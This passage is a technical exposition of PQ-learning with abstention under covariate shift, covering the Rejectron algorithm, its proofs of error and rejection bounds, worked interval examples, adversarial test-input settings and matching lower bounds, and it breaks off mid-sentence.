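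A batch can also be reused. Kalai and Kanade describe a general method for judging a new input, which substitutes it for one member of an existing test batch, reruns the abstention algorithm and uses its decision for that input. If the new input also comes from Q, the altered batch has the same distribution as the original, so the expected loss is the same. A PQ-learner does not need to be rerun, because its guarantee already covers new inputs from Q. A platform could therefore collect inputs on Monday and answer new ones immediately on Tuesday, provided that Q stays the same.

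These replies do not help with the first inputs from a new distribution, where the method detects errors but does not prevent them. For example, a daily check may find an offensive image only after thousands of people have seen it, and a hospital may recognise a new disease only after sending some patients home.

The learner also cannot do much with a single test input. In the example with N = 1,000 and n = 100, a single test input that did not occur in training is not suspicious, since such inputs make up at least 90% of P. Only repetition distinguishes x from the other unseen inputs, so the learner needs a batch large enough for x to repeat. A later section gives the number of test inputs required.

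The most serious limitation is that Q may change after the learner has chosen S. Suppose a spammer stops sending x and switches to a new randomly chosen input x′. The old test sample contains no information about x′, so the lower bound of ½(1 − ε − n/N) applies again. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' 2026 method still builds its rejection rule from a sample of test inputs, so it too needs a new sample when Q changes. The PQ guarantee does not cover an opponent who can change tactics faster than the operator can collect a batch. Research on inputs that arrive one at a time, covered later, has to use other assumptions.

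## How Rejectron chooses what to reject

To build its acceptance set, Rejectron first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then searches the class C for a rival, a classifier that fits the training labels as well as h does but disagrees with h on many test inputs. The labelled data gives no reason to prefer h to this rival, so h could be wrong wherever the two disagree. Rejectron rejects all of those inputs and looks for another rival. It stops when no rival disagrees with h on more than a small share of the test inputs.

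Earlier methods also compare classifiers that fit the same data. A reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out that Rejectron resembles active learning methods, in which a learner requests labels for inputs on which its remaining candidates disagree. In Rivest and Sloan's error-free method, the learner abstains if even one candidate disagrees with the others. Rejectron acts only on candidates that disagree with its own classifier on many test inputs, so it can answer more often.

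### The procedure

Rejectron takes the two samples of n inputs, a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, and a weight Λ, which is normally n + 1. Goldwasser and colleagues define the algorithm as follows:

1. Use ERM to find a classifier h in C that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Let the acceptance set S contain every possible input.
2. Find the classifier c in C with the highest score, where

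   score(c) = (share of test inputs that lie in S and on which c and h disagree) − Λ · (share of training inputs on which c and h disagree).

3. If the highest score is at most ε, stop and output h and S.
4. Otherwise, remove from S every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

Both shares are fractions of all n inputs, even as S shrinks. Step 4 removes a whole region, including inputs in neither sample, which gives the learner a rule for future inputs. The learner never replaces h's label with a rival's, because the training data support both equally well.

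The stopping rule works because the true labelling rule f is one of the candidate classifiers in C. In a realizable problem, f and h agree on every training input, so the score of f is exactly the share of test inputs that the learner accepts and h mislabels. If no classifier in C scores above ε, this share is at most ε, and the learner does not need to identify f. The next section extends this argument to fresh inputs and bounds the rejection rate on P.

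### Why every rival fits the training labels

The weight Λ = n + 1 makes a single disagreement on the training data outweigh any number of disagreements on the test data. If c and h disagree on one training input, the penalty is (n + 1)/n. The gain from the test inputs is at most 1, which c reaches only by disagreeing with h on all n of them. The score is therefore at most 1 − (n + 1)/n = −1/n. The classifier h has a score of 0 because it never disagrees with itself, so a classifier with a negative score cannot have the maximum score.

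Every c that Rejectron selects therefore agrees with h on all training inputs, so Rejectron never rejects a training input. In the realizable case, h labels all of these inputs correctly, so every c does too and belongs to the version space.

Any weight Λ above n has the same effect. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the method still works if an adversary adds correctly labelled training examples, as long as Λ exceeds the new total. These examples can only shrink the version space, and f always remains in it. Wrong labels, however, can make f disagree with h on some training inputs, and the large penalty would then exclude f from the search. A later section covers smaller values of Λ for noisy data.

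### Finding a rival with one ERM call

C usually contains infinitely many classifiers, so the learner cannot score them one by one. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an ERM oracle can find the highest-scoring classifier if the learner gives it an artificial data set. The data set contains Λ copies of each training input, labeled as h labels it, and one copy of each test input in S, with the opposite of h's label. A classifier that makes few mistakes on these data agrees with h on the training inputs and disagrees with it on many test inputs.

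To see that the match is exact, let A be the number of test inputs in S. Suppose c disagrees with h on D_test of them and on D_train training inputs. On the copies of the training inputs, c makes Λ·D_train mistakes. On the test inputs, it makes a mistake wherever it agrees with h, which is A − D_test times. The total is

Λ·D_train + A − D_test = A − n·score(c).

A and n are the same for every c, so the classifier with the fewest mistakes is the one with the highest score.

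The oracle must handle data that no classifier in C fits perfectly, even when the original problem is realizable. For example, a test input that also occurs in the training sample appears with both labels. Finding the best imperfect fit can be much harder than finding a perfect one, and a later section discusses this difficulty.

The copies also require a lot of computation, because the artificial data set can have n² + 2n examples, which is about 100 million when n is 10,000. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) replaces the copies with weights. Each training input has weight 1, and each of the m test inputs has weight 1/(m + 1), so all the test inputs together count for less than one training input. When m = n, the ratio between the two weights is n + 1, as in Rejectron.

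Ginsberg and colleagues instead use the search to test whether a change in the inputs is likely to harm a classifier already in use. Their method, Detectron, trains new classifiers to disagree with the existing one on the test inputs, and raises an alarm if these succeed more often than they do on fresh inputs from P. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) still uses Detectron, and reports better detection on heart-disease data with a new training objective for the disagreeing classifier.

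Detectron also handles two problems that the theory avoids. The first is that "the opposite label" has no meaning when there are more than two classes. For models such as random forests, Ginsberg and colleagues therefore include each test input once for every class other than the one the original classifier predicts, and divide its weight equally among these copies. The second problem is overfitting. Training a model to disagree on a small test sample from P made it less accurate on other inputs from P if the training went on too long, so they stop when its accuracy on held-out data has fallen by more than a set tolerance. In Rejectron's theory, a low VC dimension prevents this overfitting, because with enough training data every classifier in the version space is accurate on P.

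### The number of rounds and the form of S

Rejectron completes fewer than 1/ε rounds of rejection. A round takes place only if the score of c is above ε. The penalty can only lower the score, so c must disagree with h on more than εn of the test inputs in S. The round removes these inputs from S, and later rounds cannot remove them again. Since there are only n test inputs, T rounds require T·εn < n, so T < 1/ε.

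With ε = 0.01, Rejectron runs at most 99 rounds, followed by one last search that finds no rival with a high enough score. Including the call that produces h, it makes at most 101 ERM calls.

S may contain infinitely many inputs, so the learner does not store it as a list of inputs. It stores the classifiers h, c₁, …, c_T instead. An input x belongs to S exactly when

h(x) = c₁(x) = … = c_T(x).

To judge a new input, the learner evaluates all the stored classifiers on it, answers if they agree, and abstains otherwise. With ε = 0.01, this takes at most 100 evaluations. During training, the learner keeps a list of the test inputs that remain in S, so after each round it needs to evaluate only the new rival on that list, which takes at most n evaluations.

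### An example with ten training inputs

Let C be the class of intervals on the line, including the empty interval, which labels everything 0. The training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 5 and from 11 to 15, all labeled 0. The test inputs are 2, 3, 4, 12, 14, 20 and four copies of 8. Each sample has ten inputs, so Λ = 11. The tolerance is ε = 0.25.

Many intervals fit the training data, since any interval that avoids the ten training inputs makes no mistakes. Suppose ERM returns the empty interval, so h outputs 0 everywhere. The artificial data set for round 1 then has 110 copies of training inputs labeled 0 and ten test inputs labeled 1. The table compares some of the candidates.

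| Candidate c | Test disagreements with h | Training disagreements with h | Score | Mistakes on the artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty interval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| [7, 9] | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 6 |
| [19, 21] | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 9 |
| [4, 9] | 5 | 2 | 0.5 − 2.2 = −1.7 | 27 |
| [7, 21] | 7 | 5 | 0.7 − 5.5 = −4.8 | 58 |

The interval [7, 21] disagrees with h on the most test inputs, but it also covers five training inputs, which greatly lowers its score. The highest possible score is 0.4, which an interval reaches by covering 8 and staying between 5 and 11. Suppose the oracle returns [7, 9]. Its score of 0.4 is above 0.25, so Rejectron rejects everything from 7 to 9.

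In round 2, the test inputs 2, 3, 4, 12, 14 and 20 remain. The first five coincide with training inputs, so no interval can cover any of them without a penalty. The best rival covers only 20 and scores 1/10 = 0.1, which is below the tolerance, so Rejectron stops. The final selective classifier abstains on inputs from 7 to 9 and answers 0 everywhere else, including at 20.

Whether these answers are right depends on the true interval:

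- If the true interval is empty, all six answers are correct. Rejecting the four copies of 8 was unnecessary, but the learner had no way to know this.
- If it is [6, 10], h mislabels all four copies of 8. Rejectron has rejected them, so it makes no mistakes on the test sample.
- If it is [19, 21], the answer at 20 is wrong. This is one mistake in ten, within the tolerance of 0.25.

The true interval cannot contain both 8 and 20, because it would then also contain the training inputs from 11 to 15, whose labels are 0. So the learner makes at most one mistake on the test sample. It could have made four if it had accepted every test input.

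If the true interval is [6, 10], the learner would also mislabel a future input at 6.5, which it accepts. No test input fell near 6.5, which suggests that such inputs are uncommon under Q. If they were common, the test sample would probably contain several, and a rival that also covered them would have scored higher than [7, 9].

The tolerance ε determines how high a score must be for Rejectron to reject anything. With ε = 0.05, the score of 0.1 in round 2 would be high enough, and Rejectron would also reject the region around 20. It would then make no mistakes on the test sample under any of the possible true intervals, but it would answer only five of the ten inputs. With ε = 0.4, it would stop before rejecting anything.

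This behaviour matches the previous section's rule of rejecting any gap with more than k test inputs. Here k is 2, because a gap needs at least three of the ten test inputs to score above 0.25. The error-free method would reject every number other than the ten training inputs, but Rejectron accepts 2.5, for example, because a tiny interval around it covers no test inputs and scores 0.

The result also depends on which h the oracle returns, even among classifiers that fit the training data equally well. If ERM had returned [7, 9] instead of the empty interval, h would label the four copies of 8 positive. The best rival in round 1 would then be an interval around 20, such as [19, 21], which disagrees with h on all four copies of 8 and on 20, for a score of 0.5. Rejectron would reject both regions in a single round and answer only five test inputs. The same guarantees hold for either choice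 of h.

### Why separating training inputs from test inputs is not enough

A simpler approach is to train one classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs and reject every input it classifies as a test input. Rejectron does this in round 1 of the interval example because h outputs 0 everywhere, so the artificial data set labels every training input 0 and every test input 1. The two approaches differ when h labels some inputs 1 and others 0.

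The simpler approach can reject inputs whose labels are certain. In the previous section's example with positive training inputs at 4, 5 and 6, suppose many test inputs are at 5.5. The interval [5.4, 5.6] separates those test inputs perfectly from the training data, so the learner would reject them, although their label must be positive. Rejectron accepts 5.5 because no classifier in the version space disagrees with h there.

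The approach can also accept inputs that the learner should reject. Kalai and Kanade show this with the four-point example from the previous section, where C is the class of halfspaces bounded by lines through the origin. The learner should accept the training inputs u and −u, and reject v and −v, which occur only under Q.

No classifier in C can make this separation, which requires giving v and −v the label 1, for "test", and u and −u the label 0. A line through the origin that misses all four points puts opposite points on opposite sides, so its classifier gives the label 1 to exactly one of u and −u and exactly one of v and −v. A learner that rejected the points labeled 1 would reject half of P and still accept one of the two points whose labels are unknown.

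Rejectron solves the same problem with the same class. Let u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and suppose u has the label 1 and −u the label 0. ERM might return the classifier h that outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 0, which labels v as 1 and −v as 0. The classifier c that outputs 1 when x₁ − x₂ > 0 agrees with h on u and −u but disagrees on v and −v. About half of the test inputs are at v or −v, so c has a score of about 0.5. If the tolerance is below that score, Rejectron rejects the region where h and c disagree. This region is the set of points where |x₂| > |x₁|, so it contains v and −v but not u or −u. In the next round, no classifier in the class that fits the training data disagrees with h on the remaining test inputs, so the search ends. The selective classifier makes no errors on Q and rejects nothing from P.

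The search succeeds because a halfspace can now produce the artificial labels. Reversing h's labels at v and −v still leaves the two points with opposite labels, whereas the separator had to give them the same label. The rejected region is a pair of opposite wedges, which is not a halfspace. By comparing two classifiers from C, Rejectron can reject regions that no single classifier in C could define.

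Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with halfspaces whose boundary can be any straight line. In their drawing, a dense cluster of test inputs lies close to some negative training inputs but might be entirely positive. No line separates the cluster from the training data, so a halfspace trained to recognise test inputs would miss it. Two lines that both classify the training data correctly can still give the whole cluster opposite labels, and Rejectron then rejects it.

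Kalai and Kanade avoid the problem differently. They divide the inputs according to whether h outputs 0 or 1, then separate training inputs from test inputs within each part. In the four-point example, each part contains only one point from each opposite pair, so a line through the origin can separate the two points. A later section describes their algorithm, which needs a weaker oracle than ERM.

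## The error and rejection bounds, and how they are proved

Rejectron's stopping rule limits mistakes on the test inputs it has seen, but PQ-learning requires few errors on fresh inputs from Q and few rejections of fresh inputs from P. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that Rejectron achieves both in every realizable problem. They also proved a version of this result in which an adversary picks the test inputs one by one.

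### The guarantee for future inputs

Suppose Rejectron runs with the tolerance

ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n,

where d is the VC dimension of C, n is the size of each sample and ln is the natural logarithm. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

err_Q ≤ 2ε* and rej_P ≤ ε*.

P and Q do not appear in the formula, so the guarantee is the same whether they are identical or have no input in common. The two rates add up to at most 3ε*, which approaches 0 as n grows. Rejectron can therefore PQ-learn any class of finite VC dimension, given an ERM oracle.

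The table shows the bounds for d = 10 and δ = 0.05.

| Examples n from each distribution | Bound on err_Q | Bound on rej_P |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.099 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.068 | 0.034 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.023 | 0.012 |

With 10,000 examples the guarantee is close to useless, since labeling every input by a coin flip gives an expected error rate of 0.5 and rejects nothing. Reducing ε* to 0.01 takes about 14 million examples. The failure probability δ matters much less. With a million examples, reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises ε* by less than 0.0001.

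### Few errors on the test sample

The first step of the proof involves no probability. As the previous section explained, Rejectron cannot stop while it accepts more than εn test inputs that h mislabels, because the true rule f is still available as a rival.

This holds for every training sample and every list of test inputs, however they were chosen. Showing that Rejectron rejects little of P is harder.

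### Few rejections from P

With the weight Λ = n + 1, Rejectron never rejects a training input in a realizable problem. Although the training inputs are a random sample from P, this doesn't by itself prove that Rejectron rejects few other inputs from P, because it chose S to include those particular inputs. A set S containing only the n training inputs would also reject none of them, yet it might reject almost all of P. The proof therefore has to use the fact that Rejectron builds S from a small number of classifiers in C.

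The standard guarantee for P = Q already gives a short proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the version space has an error rate on P of at most

ξ₀ = (2/n)·(d·log₂(2n) + log₂(2/δ)).

After T rounds, Rejectron has stored h and T rivals, all of them in the version space. It rejects an input only if h and some rival disagree there, so at least one of these T + 1 classifiers must be wrong about it. Hence

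rej_P ≤ (T + 1)·ξ₀.

For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million examples, ξ₀ is about 0.0004. If Rejectron stops after three rounds, it rejects at most 0.17% of P, far less than the 3.4% in the table, which assumes the largest possible number of rounds. Since T is less than 1/ε, T + 1 is at most 2/ε, and the bound on rej_P is of order d·log n/(nε).

Goldwasser and colleagues give a longer proof, in which they count the possible acceptance sets directly. They need this count anyway to bound the errors on Q.

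By Sauer's lemma, a classifier in C can label any 2n points in at most about (2n)^d ways. The T + 1 stored classifiers can therefore label them in at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) combinations, and each combination determines which of the points lie in S. (If Rejectron stops early, we can fill the list with copies of h, which leaves S unchanged.) With d = 10, a million examples and ε = 0.034, there are at most 29 rounds, so the two million points can be divided into accepted and rejected ones in at most about 10^1,890 ways, out of about 10^602,060 conceivable ways.

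The swapping step compares the n training inputs with n fresh inputs from P. Both samples come from the same distribution, so we can generate them by drawing 2n inputs together and splitting them at random into two halves. If a fixed acceptance set rejects s of the 2n inputs, it rejects none of the training inputs only when all s land in the fresh half. The first lands there with probability 1/2, the second then does so with probability (n−1)/(2n−1), which is slightly less, and so on, so the probability that all s do is at most 2^(−s). For example, if the set rejects 4 of 20 inputs, the exact probability is 4.3% and the bound is 6.25%.

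An acceptance set that rejects none of the training inputs but at least a share ξ of the fresh ones therefore turns up with probability at most 2^(−ξn). Adding this up over all the possible sets gives

(2n)^(d(T+1)) · 2^(−ξn),

which equals δ when

ξ = (1/n)·(d(T+1)·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)).

So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every set that Rejectron could build without rejecting a training input rejects at most a fraction ξ of the fresh sample. The S it does build is one of these sets, so the bound holds for S however the test inputs influenced the choice.

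The last step goes from the fresh sample to P itself. If S rejected more than a share ξ of P, then at least half the time a fresh sample would contain ξn/2 or more rejected inputs. Allowing for this doubles the main term, and with T + 1 ≤ 2/ε the result is

rej_P ≤ (2/n)·((2d/ε)·log₂(2n) + log₂(2/δ)), with probability at least 1 − δ.

This general bound can be very loose for a particular class. In the earlier interval example, with 10,000 negative training inputs and at most 1% errors on the test sample, the learner rejects less than 6% of P on average, as the analysis of the gaps between training inputs showed. For the same numbers, with d = 2 and δ = 0.05, the general bound is above 1, so it gives no information.

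### Few errors on fresh inputs from Q

Rejectron uses the test sample to choose S, so a low error rate on that sample might be misleading. The algorithm could reject the particular test inputs that h gets wrong but still accept similar inputs from Q that h also gets wrong.

The same kind of count limits this. The training data determine h before the learner looks at the test sample, so S can vary only through the T rivals. On 2n points, the set of inputs that are accepted and mislabelled can take at most (2n)^(dT) forms. Goldwasser and colleagues combine this count with a standard 1989 theorem by Blumer and colleagues. The probability that any such set contains at most a share ε of the test sample but more than 2ε of Q is at most

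8·(2n)^(dT) · e^(−εn/8).

Since T is at most 1/ε, this is no more than δ if

εn/8 ≥ (d/ε)·ln(2n) + ln(8/δ).

Multiplying both sides by 8ε/n gives a quadratic condition on ε that holds for every ε ≥ √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(8/δ)/n. Splitting the failure probability equally between errors and rejections changes the 8 inside the last logarithm to 16, which gives the formula for ε*.

For a smaller ε, the guarantee err_Q ≤ 2ε no longer holds. A lower tolerance permits more rounds and therefore more possible acceptance sets, too many for n test inputs to give reliable estimates for all of them at once. The theorem of Blumer and colleagues still gives a bound on err_Q of order d·log n/(nε), but that bound rises as ε falls. Lowering ε well below ε* therefore weakens the guarantees for both errors and rejections.

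### Where the square root comes from

For tolerances ε of at least ε*, the user can trade errors against rejections. The error bound is proportional to ε and the rejection bound to d·log n/(nε), so halving one doubles the other. With d = 10 and a million examples, a tolerance of 0.1 limits the error rate on Q to 20% and the rejection rate on P to 0.8%, while a tolerance of 0.034 limits them to 6.8% and about 2.5%.

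The square root appears when we balance the two. Ignoring constants, they are equal when

ε = d·log n/(nε), or ε = √(d·log n/n).

Halving both bounds therefore takes roughly four times as much data, whereas twice as much is enough in ordinary learning with P = Q. With d = 10 and a million examples, the ordinary error bound is the 0.0004 calculated above, about 80 times smaller than ε*. The next section shows that for some classes no learner can avoid the square root.

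A learner that knew P and Q exactly and used the ideal acceptance set S* described earlier would face a similar trade-off. This set limits the rejection rate on P to ε and the error rate on Q to err_P(h)/ε. The product of the two limits is err_P(h), which is again of order d·log n/n.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues obtain the same relationship with a different algorithm. For a permitted rejection rate ρ, their bound on the error rate on Q is (λ + err_P(h))/ρ, up to a small extra term, where λ measures how badly the best classifier in C fits both distributions. In the realizable case λ is 0, so the bound becomes err_P(h)/ρ, up to the same extra term. Halving ρ again doubles this bound.

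### An adversary who picks the test inputs

The guarantee so far assumes that the test inputs are random draws from some Q. A spammer does not have to sample from any distribution and can choose each message with the others in mind. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also analyse the transductive setting, in which the learner is judged on the very test inputs it receives. The order of events is as follows:

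1. The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and trains h.
2. Nature draws n "honest" test inputs from P.
3. An adversary looks at the training data, the honest test inputs, f, h and the learner's code, and replaces as many of the honest inputs as it likes with anything at all.
4. The learner receives the resulting n test inputs without labels, and without knowing which ones the adversary replaced. It then chooses S.

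This is a "white-box" adversary, because it can look inside h instead of only observing its outputs. It also has unlimited computing power.

The learner again has two goals. The first is to make few mistakes on the final test inputs, including the adversary's. The second is for S to contain nearly all of the honest inputs, counting even those that the adversary removed. With the tolerance

ε* = √(2d·log₂(2n)/n) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ),

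Rejectron misclassifies at most a fraction ε* of the final test inputs, and S excludes at most a fraction ε* of the honest ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, both bounds hold simultaneously for every possible set of replacements.

For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, this ε* is about 0.17 with 10,000 examples and 0.02 with a million. The bounds are tighter than those for future inputs because the proof doesn't need the steps that extend results from samples to distributions.

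### Why knowing the algorithm does not help the adversary

The proof reuses two steps from above. The error bound holds with certainty for any list of test inputs, including the worst one. The swapping argument bounds rejections by comparing the training inputs with the honest test inputs, both of which are random samples from P. It covers every acceptance set that Rejectron could build from at most 1/ε + 1 classifiers without rejecting a training input. The adversary's replacements affect which of these sets Rejectron chooses, but all of them exclude few honest inputs.

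With high probability over the draws of the training inputs and the honest test inputs, the bounds hold for every list of replacements simultaneously, including one that an adversary chooses after seeing the samples. A weaker theorem might guarantee only that, for any fixed list, the bounds hold with probability 1 − δ. An adversary could then look at the samples and search for a list on which the bounds fail.

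Rejectron is deterministic if its ERM oracle is, so the adversary can calculate in advance which S each list of replacements would produce. The theorem's bounds hold even when the adversary does this.

A reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues asked why the game uses a finite set of honest inputs instead of measuring rejections on P directly. The paper explains that this makes the guarantee stronger, because the adversary may see the honest inputs before it acts. It could then try to pick replacements that get those particular inputs rejected, even if S rejected little of P overall.

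The guarantee for future inputs also holds against a more powerful adversary than the definition of PQ-learning requires. The bound on rej_P holds for all test samples at once, and the bound on err_Q holds for each fixed training sample. An adversary may therefore choose Q after seeing the training data and h, as long as the test inputs are then drawn randomly from Q. Goldwasser and colleagues mention this extension but do not write it out because the notation becomes cumbersome.

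*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) sets separate limits on errors and rejections. It reports that its positive results for realizable PQ-learning also hold in the adversarial setting.

### False rejections

Rejecting an input is usually the right decision when the adversary has replaced it with something unlike the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore define a *false rejection* as the rejection of a test input that the adversary left unchanged. Every false rejection is an unchanged input outside S, so at most a fraction ε* of the test inputs are falsely rejected. The total fraction of test inputs rejected is at most ε* plus the fraction that the adversary replaced. This matches the earlier bound rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q), with the fraction of replaced inputs in place of the total variation distance.

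Suppose there are a million test inputs and the adversary replaces 300,000 of them. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, Rejectron makes at most about 20,500 errors in total and wrongly rejects at most about 20,500 of the 700,000 unchanged inputs. It may reject all 300,000 replacements.

### Extra training examples from the adversary

The guarantees also hold if an adversary adds correctly labelled examples to the training data, provided the learner raises Λ as described in the previous section. The added examples may affect which h the learner picks, but the swapping argument covers every possible h. Rejectron still accepts all n original training inputs, which limits how much of P it can reject.

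The bounds depend only on the number of original examples. If an adversary adds 90,000 examples to a random sample of 10,000, the guarantee is the same as for the 10,000 alone, because the additions might all be copies of a single input. The adversary is not allowed to remove any of the original examples or give false labels.

### What the adversary can still do

The adversary can cause the classifier to reject the inputs it substitutes. This is harmless if those inputs are spam, but it can do harm if they replaced something that mattered. For example, someone who can tamper with a patient's scan before it reaches the classifier can prevent the patient from getting an automatic diagnosis. The theorem limits wrong answers and false rejections, but not the number of people who lose an answer this way.

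The adversary can also cause some false rejections. In the earlier example with training inputs at 1 to 5 and 11 to 15, enough test inputs at 8 cause Rejectron to reject everything from 7 to 9, including an honest input at 7.5. The adversary can force only a limited number of rejection rounds, because each one uses up more than εn test inputs. With ε = 0.02, there can be at most 49 rounds, and together they exclude at most about 2% of the honest inputs.

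In a batch of a million with ε = 0.02, the bound also allows up to 20,000 accepted errors, which could all be copies of one explicit image that h mislabels. An ordinary classifier might let through a million copies, so Rejectron greatly reduces the damage from a flood of spam. But it offers little protection when a single success is enough, as with a malicious file that needs to get past a filter only once.

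The same paper's first reviewer objected that an adversary with access to h would probably have access to S too and would choose inputs from within S, starting an arms race in which the learner adapts S to each new attack. The guarantee does not cover inputs that the adversary creates after the learner has fixed S, but it still protects a learner that finds a new S for every batch, even if the adversary has seen every earlier S. The limit on errors holds with certainty in each batch. The limit on rejections fails with probability at most δ per batch, so it holds in all of k batches with probability at least 1 − kδ. Covering 1,000 batches of a million inputs each with the same overall failure probability raises ε* by only about 0.00001.

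This protection requires the adversary to commit to a whole batch before the learner responds. Montasser makes a similar point about attackers limited to small perturbations. Such an attacker is weaker when it must alter every input in a batch at once than when it can tailor an attack to a single input, because the learner can study all the altered inputs together.

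## Why the rate is √(d/n), and what changes when abstaining has a price

Ignoring logarithmic factors, Rejectron's error and rejection bounds shrink as √(d/n), while ordinary learning with P = Q achieves d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the square-root rate for every class. Kalai and Kanade later traced this rate to the way PQ-learning counts errors and rejections, and showed that the bound has a d/n term instead if each abstention on a test input has a fixed price.

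### A problem that is hard for every learner

In the proof of the lower bound, the inputs are the positive integers. C contains every function that is 1 at exactly d integers and 0 elsewhere, so its VC dimension is d. P is uniform over the integers from 1 to 8n, where n is the number of labelled examples, and Q is uniform over the first k = √(8dn) of them. The true function f is 1 at d points chosen at random from those first k. The learner may be given all of this information except the locations of the d points.

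For example, with d = 5 and n = 100,000, P covers 800,000 integers and Q covers the first 2,000, five of which are positive.

The training sample is typically too sparse to contain most of the positives. Each integer from 1 to k occurs in it with probability just under 1/8, so on average it contains less than an eighth of the k test points and less than an eighth of the d positives. These two fractions sum to at most 1/4 on average, so by Markov's inequality their sum is at most 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. When that happens, at least half of the test points and at least half of the positives are unseen.

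Nothing in the data distinguishes one unseen test point from another. The total cost is a sum over points, so the best choice for one unseen point is the best choice for all of them. The learner has three options:

- **Reject them.** There are at least k/2 of these points, each with probability 1/(8n) under P, so rej_P ≥ k/(16n) = √(d/(32n)).
- **Answer 0.** At least d/2 of them are positive, each with probability 1/k under Q, so err_Q ≥ d/(2k) = √(d/(32n)).
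- **Answer 1.** At least k/2 − d of them are negative, so err_Q ≥ 1/2 − d/k. This is at least 1/4 if n ≥ 2d.

For any learner, rej_P + err_Q is at least √(d/(32n)) in at least half of all cases, so its average is at least half of that, or about 0.09·√(d/n). Since this is an average over the random choice of f, every learner does at least this badly on some f in C.

In the numerical example, the training sample contains about 235 of the 2,000 test points. Rejecting the other 1,765 gives a rejection rate of 0.22% on P. Answering 0 on them misses 4.4 of the five positives on average, which is an error rate of 0.22% on Q. Answering 1 on them gives an error rate of 88% on Q. For comparison, d/n is 0.005%.

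The first two options are equally bad because of how wide Q is. If Q covered only the first 200 integers, rejecting the unseen ones would reject about 0.02% of P. If it covered the first 20,000, answering 0 would be wrong on only about 0.02% of Q. The width √(8dn) is the one at which both options do badly.

This lower bound matches Rejectron's bound in its dependence on d and n, apart from the logarithm, but the constants differ greatly. For d = 5, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, Rejectron's theorem limits the sum of the two rates to about 21%, while the lower bound shows only that some problem forces an average of 0.06%. The lower bound also uses a different P and Q for each n, so it does not rule out faster progress on a fixed pair of distributions as n grows. It applies only to particular classes, and for parity functions and other classes with a finite star number, the error-free method described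 earlier avoids the square root.

### Why unlimited test inputs do not help

The distribution Q in this proof is fixed and does not depend on f. A learner that knows Q could generate any number of test inputs itself, so a real test sample would give it no new information. In the earlier example, Q always returned a single point x, so the test inputs showed which unseen input mattered. Here Q gives each of the five positives the same probability as each of the other 1,995 points.

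A learner therefore needs at least order d/ε² labelled examples to keep errors plus rejections below ε, even with infinitely many unlabelled inputs. The proof does not show how many test inputs are necessary in the PQ model. Goldwasser and colleagues think a similar construction could probably give a lower bound of order √(1/n) + 1/m, where m is the number of test inputs. If that were the true rate, a learner would need far fewer test inputs than labelled examples.

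In the transductive setting, where an adversary picks the test inputs one by one, they proved that both samples must be large. For some class of VC dimension d, and any m and n of at least 4d, the adversary can force the errors on the test sample plus the rejections of honest inputs to average at least order

√(d/min(m, n)).

The learner thus needs order d/ε² training inputs and order d/ε² test inputs.

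When the labelled sample is smaller than the test sample, the adversary ignores the honest inputs and draws its test inputs from the Q described above. When the test sample is smaller, it needs a different strategy. Suppose there are a million training inputs and 10,000 test inputs, with d = 4. P is uniform over the first eight million integers, and the four positives can be anywhere among them. The adversary takes 200 honest test inputs that have label 0 and are absent from the training data. It adds two positives that are also absent from the training data, and puts 49 copies of each of these 202 integers into the test set. It fills the remaining 102 places with 8,000,001, which the learner can safely label 0. In general, the adversary uses about √(md) honest inputs and d/2 positives.

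The learner sees 202 unfamiliar integers, each repeated 49 times, and cannot tell which two are positive. If it rejects them all, it excludes 200 of the 10,000 honest inputs, or 2%. If it answers 0, it makes 98 errors, or about 1%. If it answers 1, it makes 9,800 errors. More labelled data would help only if it included these integers. Repetition is normally the learner's best evidence of an attack, but here the adversary repeats honest inputs as often as the positives.

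Later work has not improved the square-root rate in the original model, and the lower bound leaves only logarithmic and constant factors to gain for a general class. Chandrasekaran and colleagues improved running times and the dependence on label noise, but not this rate. In 2026, Goel and colleagues still treated order 1/ε² labelled examples as tight when each input has one correct answer. They also found that the problem becomes harder when the correct behaviour is random, as when an expert takes an action with some probability. For a class of 2^d such behaviours, up to a constant in the exponent, the learner needs order d/ε³ labelled examples, even if it knows P and Q and makes only one decision. At ε = 0.01, this is 100 times the usual number, ignoring constants. Their proof covers "proper" learners, which follow some member of the class whenever they don't abstain.

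### The cost of keeping two separate scores

Kalai and Kanade object that PQ-learning's guarantee is of order √(d/n) even when P = Q, although an ordinary classifier would then achieve d/n without abstaining. They attribute this to limiting rejections on P and errors on Q separately. The difficult inputs are rare under P but common under Q, with P(x) around √(d/n) times Q(x). Rejecting a large group of them means rejecting about √(d/n) of P, while classifying them may cause errors on about √(d/n) of Q. In the example with 2,000 test points, each point is 400 times as likely under Q as under P.

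This objection applies to the theorem, but Rejectron itself does better when P = Q. In that case, any two classifiers in the version space agree on nearly all test inputs. With d = 10 and a million examples, a bound in Kalai and Kanade's paper shows that, with 95% probability, no two of them disagree on more than 0.042% of the test sample. Rejectron's recommended tolerance is about 3.4%, so its first search finds no rival with a high enough score. It rejects nothing and makes errors at the ordinary d/n rate. But the user does not know that P = Q, and the general theorem guarantees only the weaker bound.

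### A fixed price for each abstention

Kalai and Kanade return to a model of Chow's in which an error costs 1 and an abstention costs a fixed amount α, usually much less than 1. In a hospital, α might represent the cost of sending a scan to a radiologist, relative to the harm of a wrong automatic diagnosis. The learner's loss on a batch of n test inputs is

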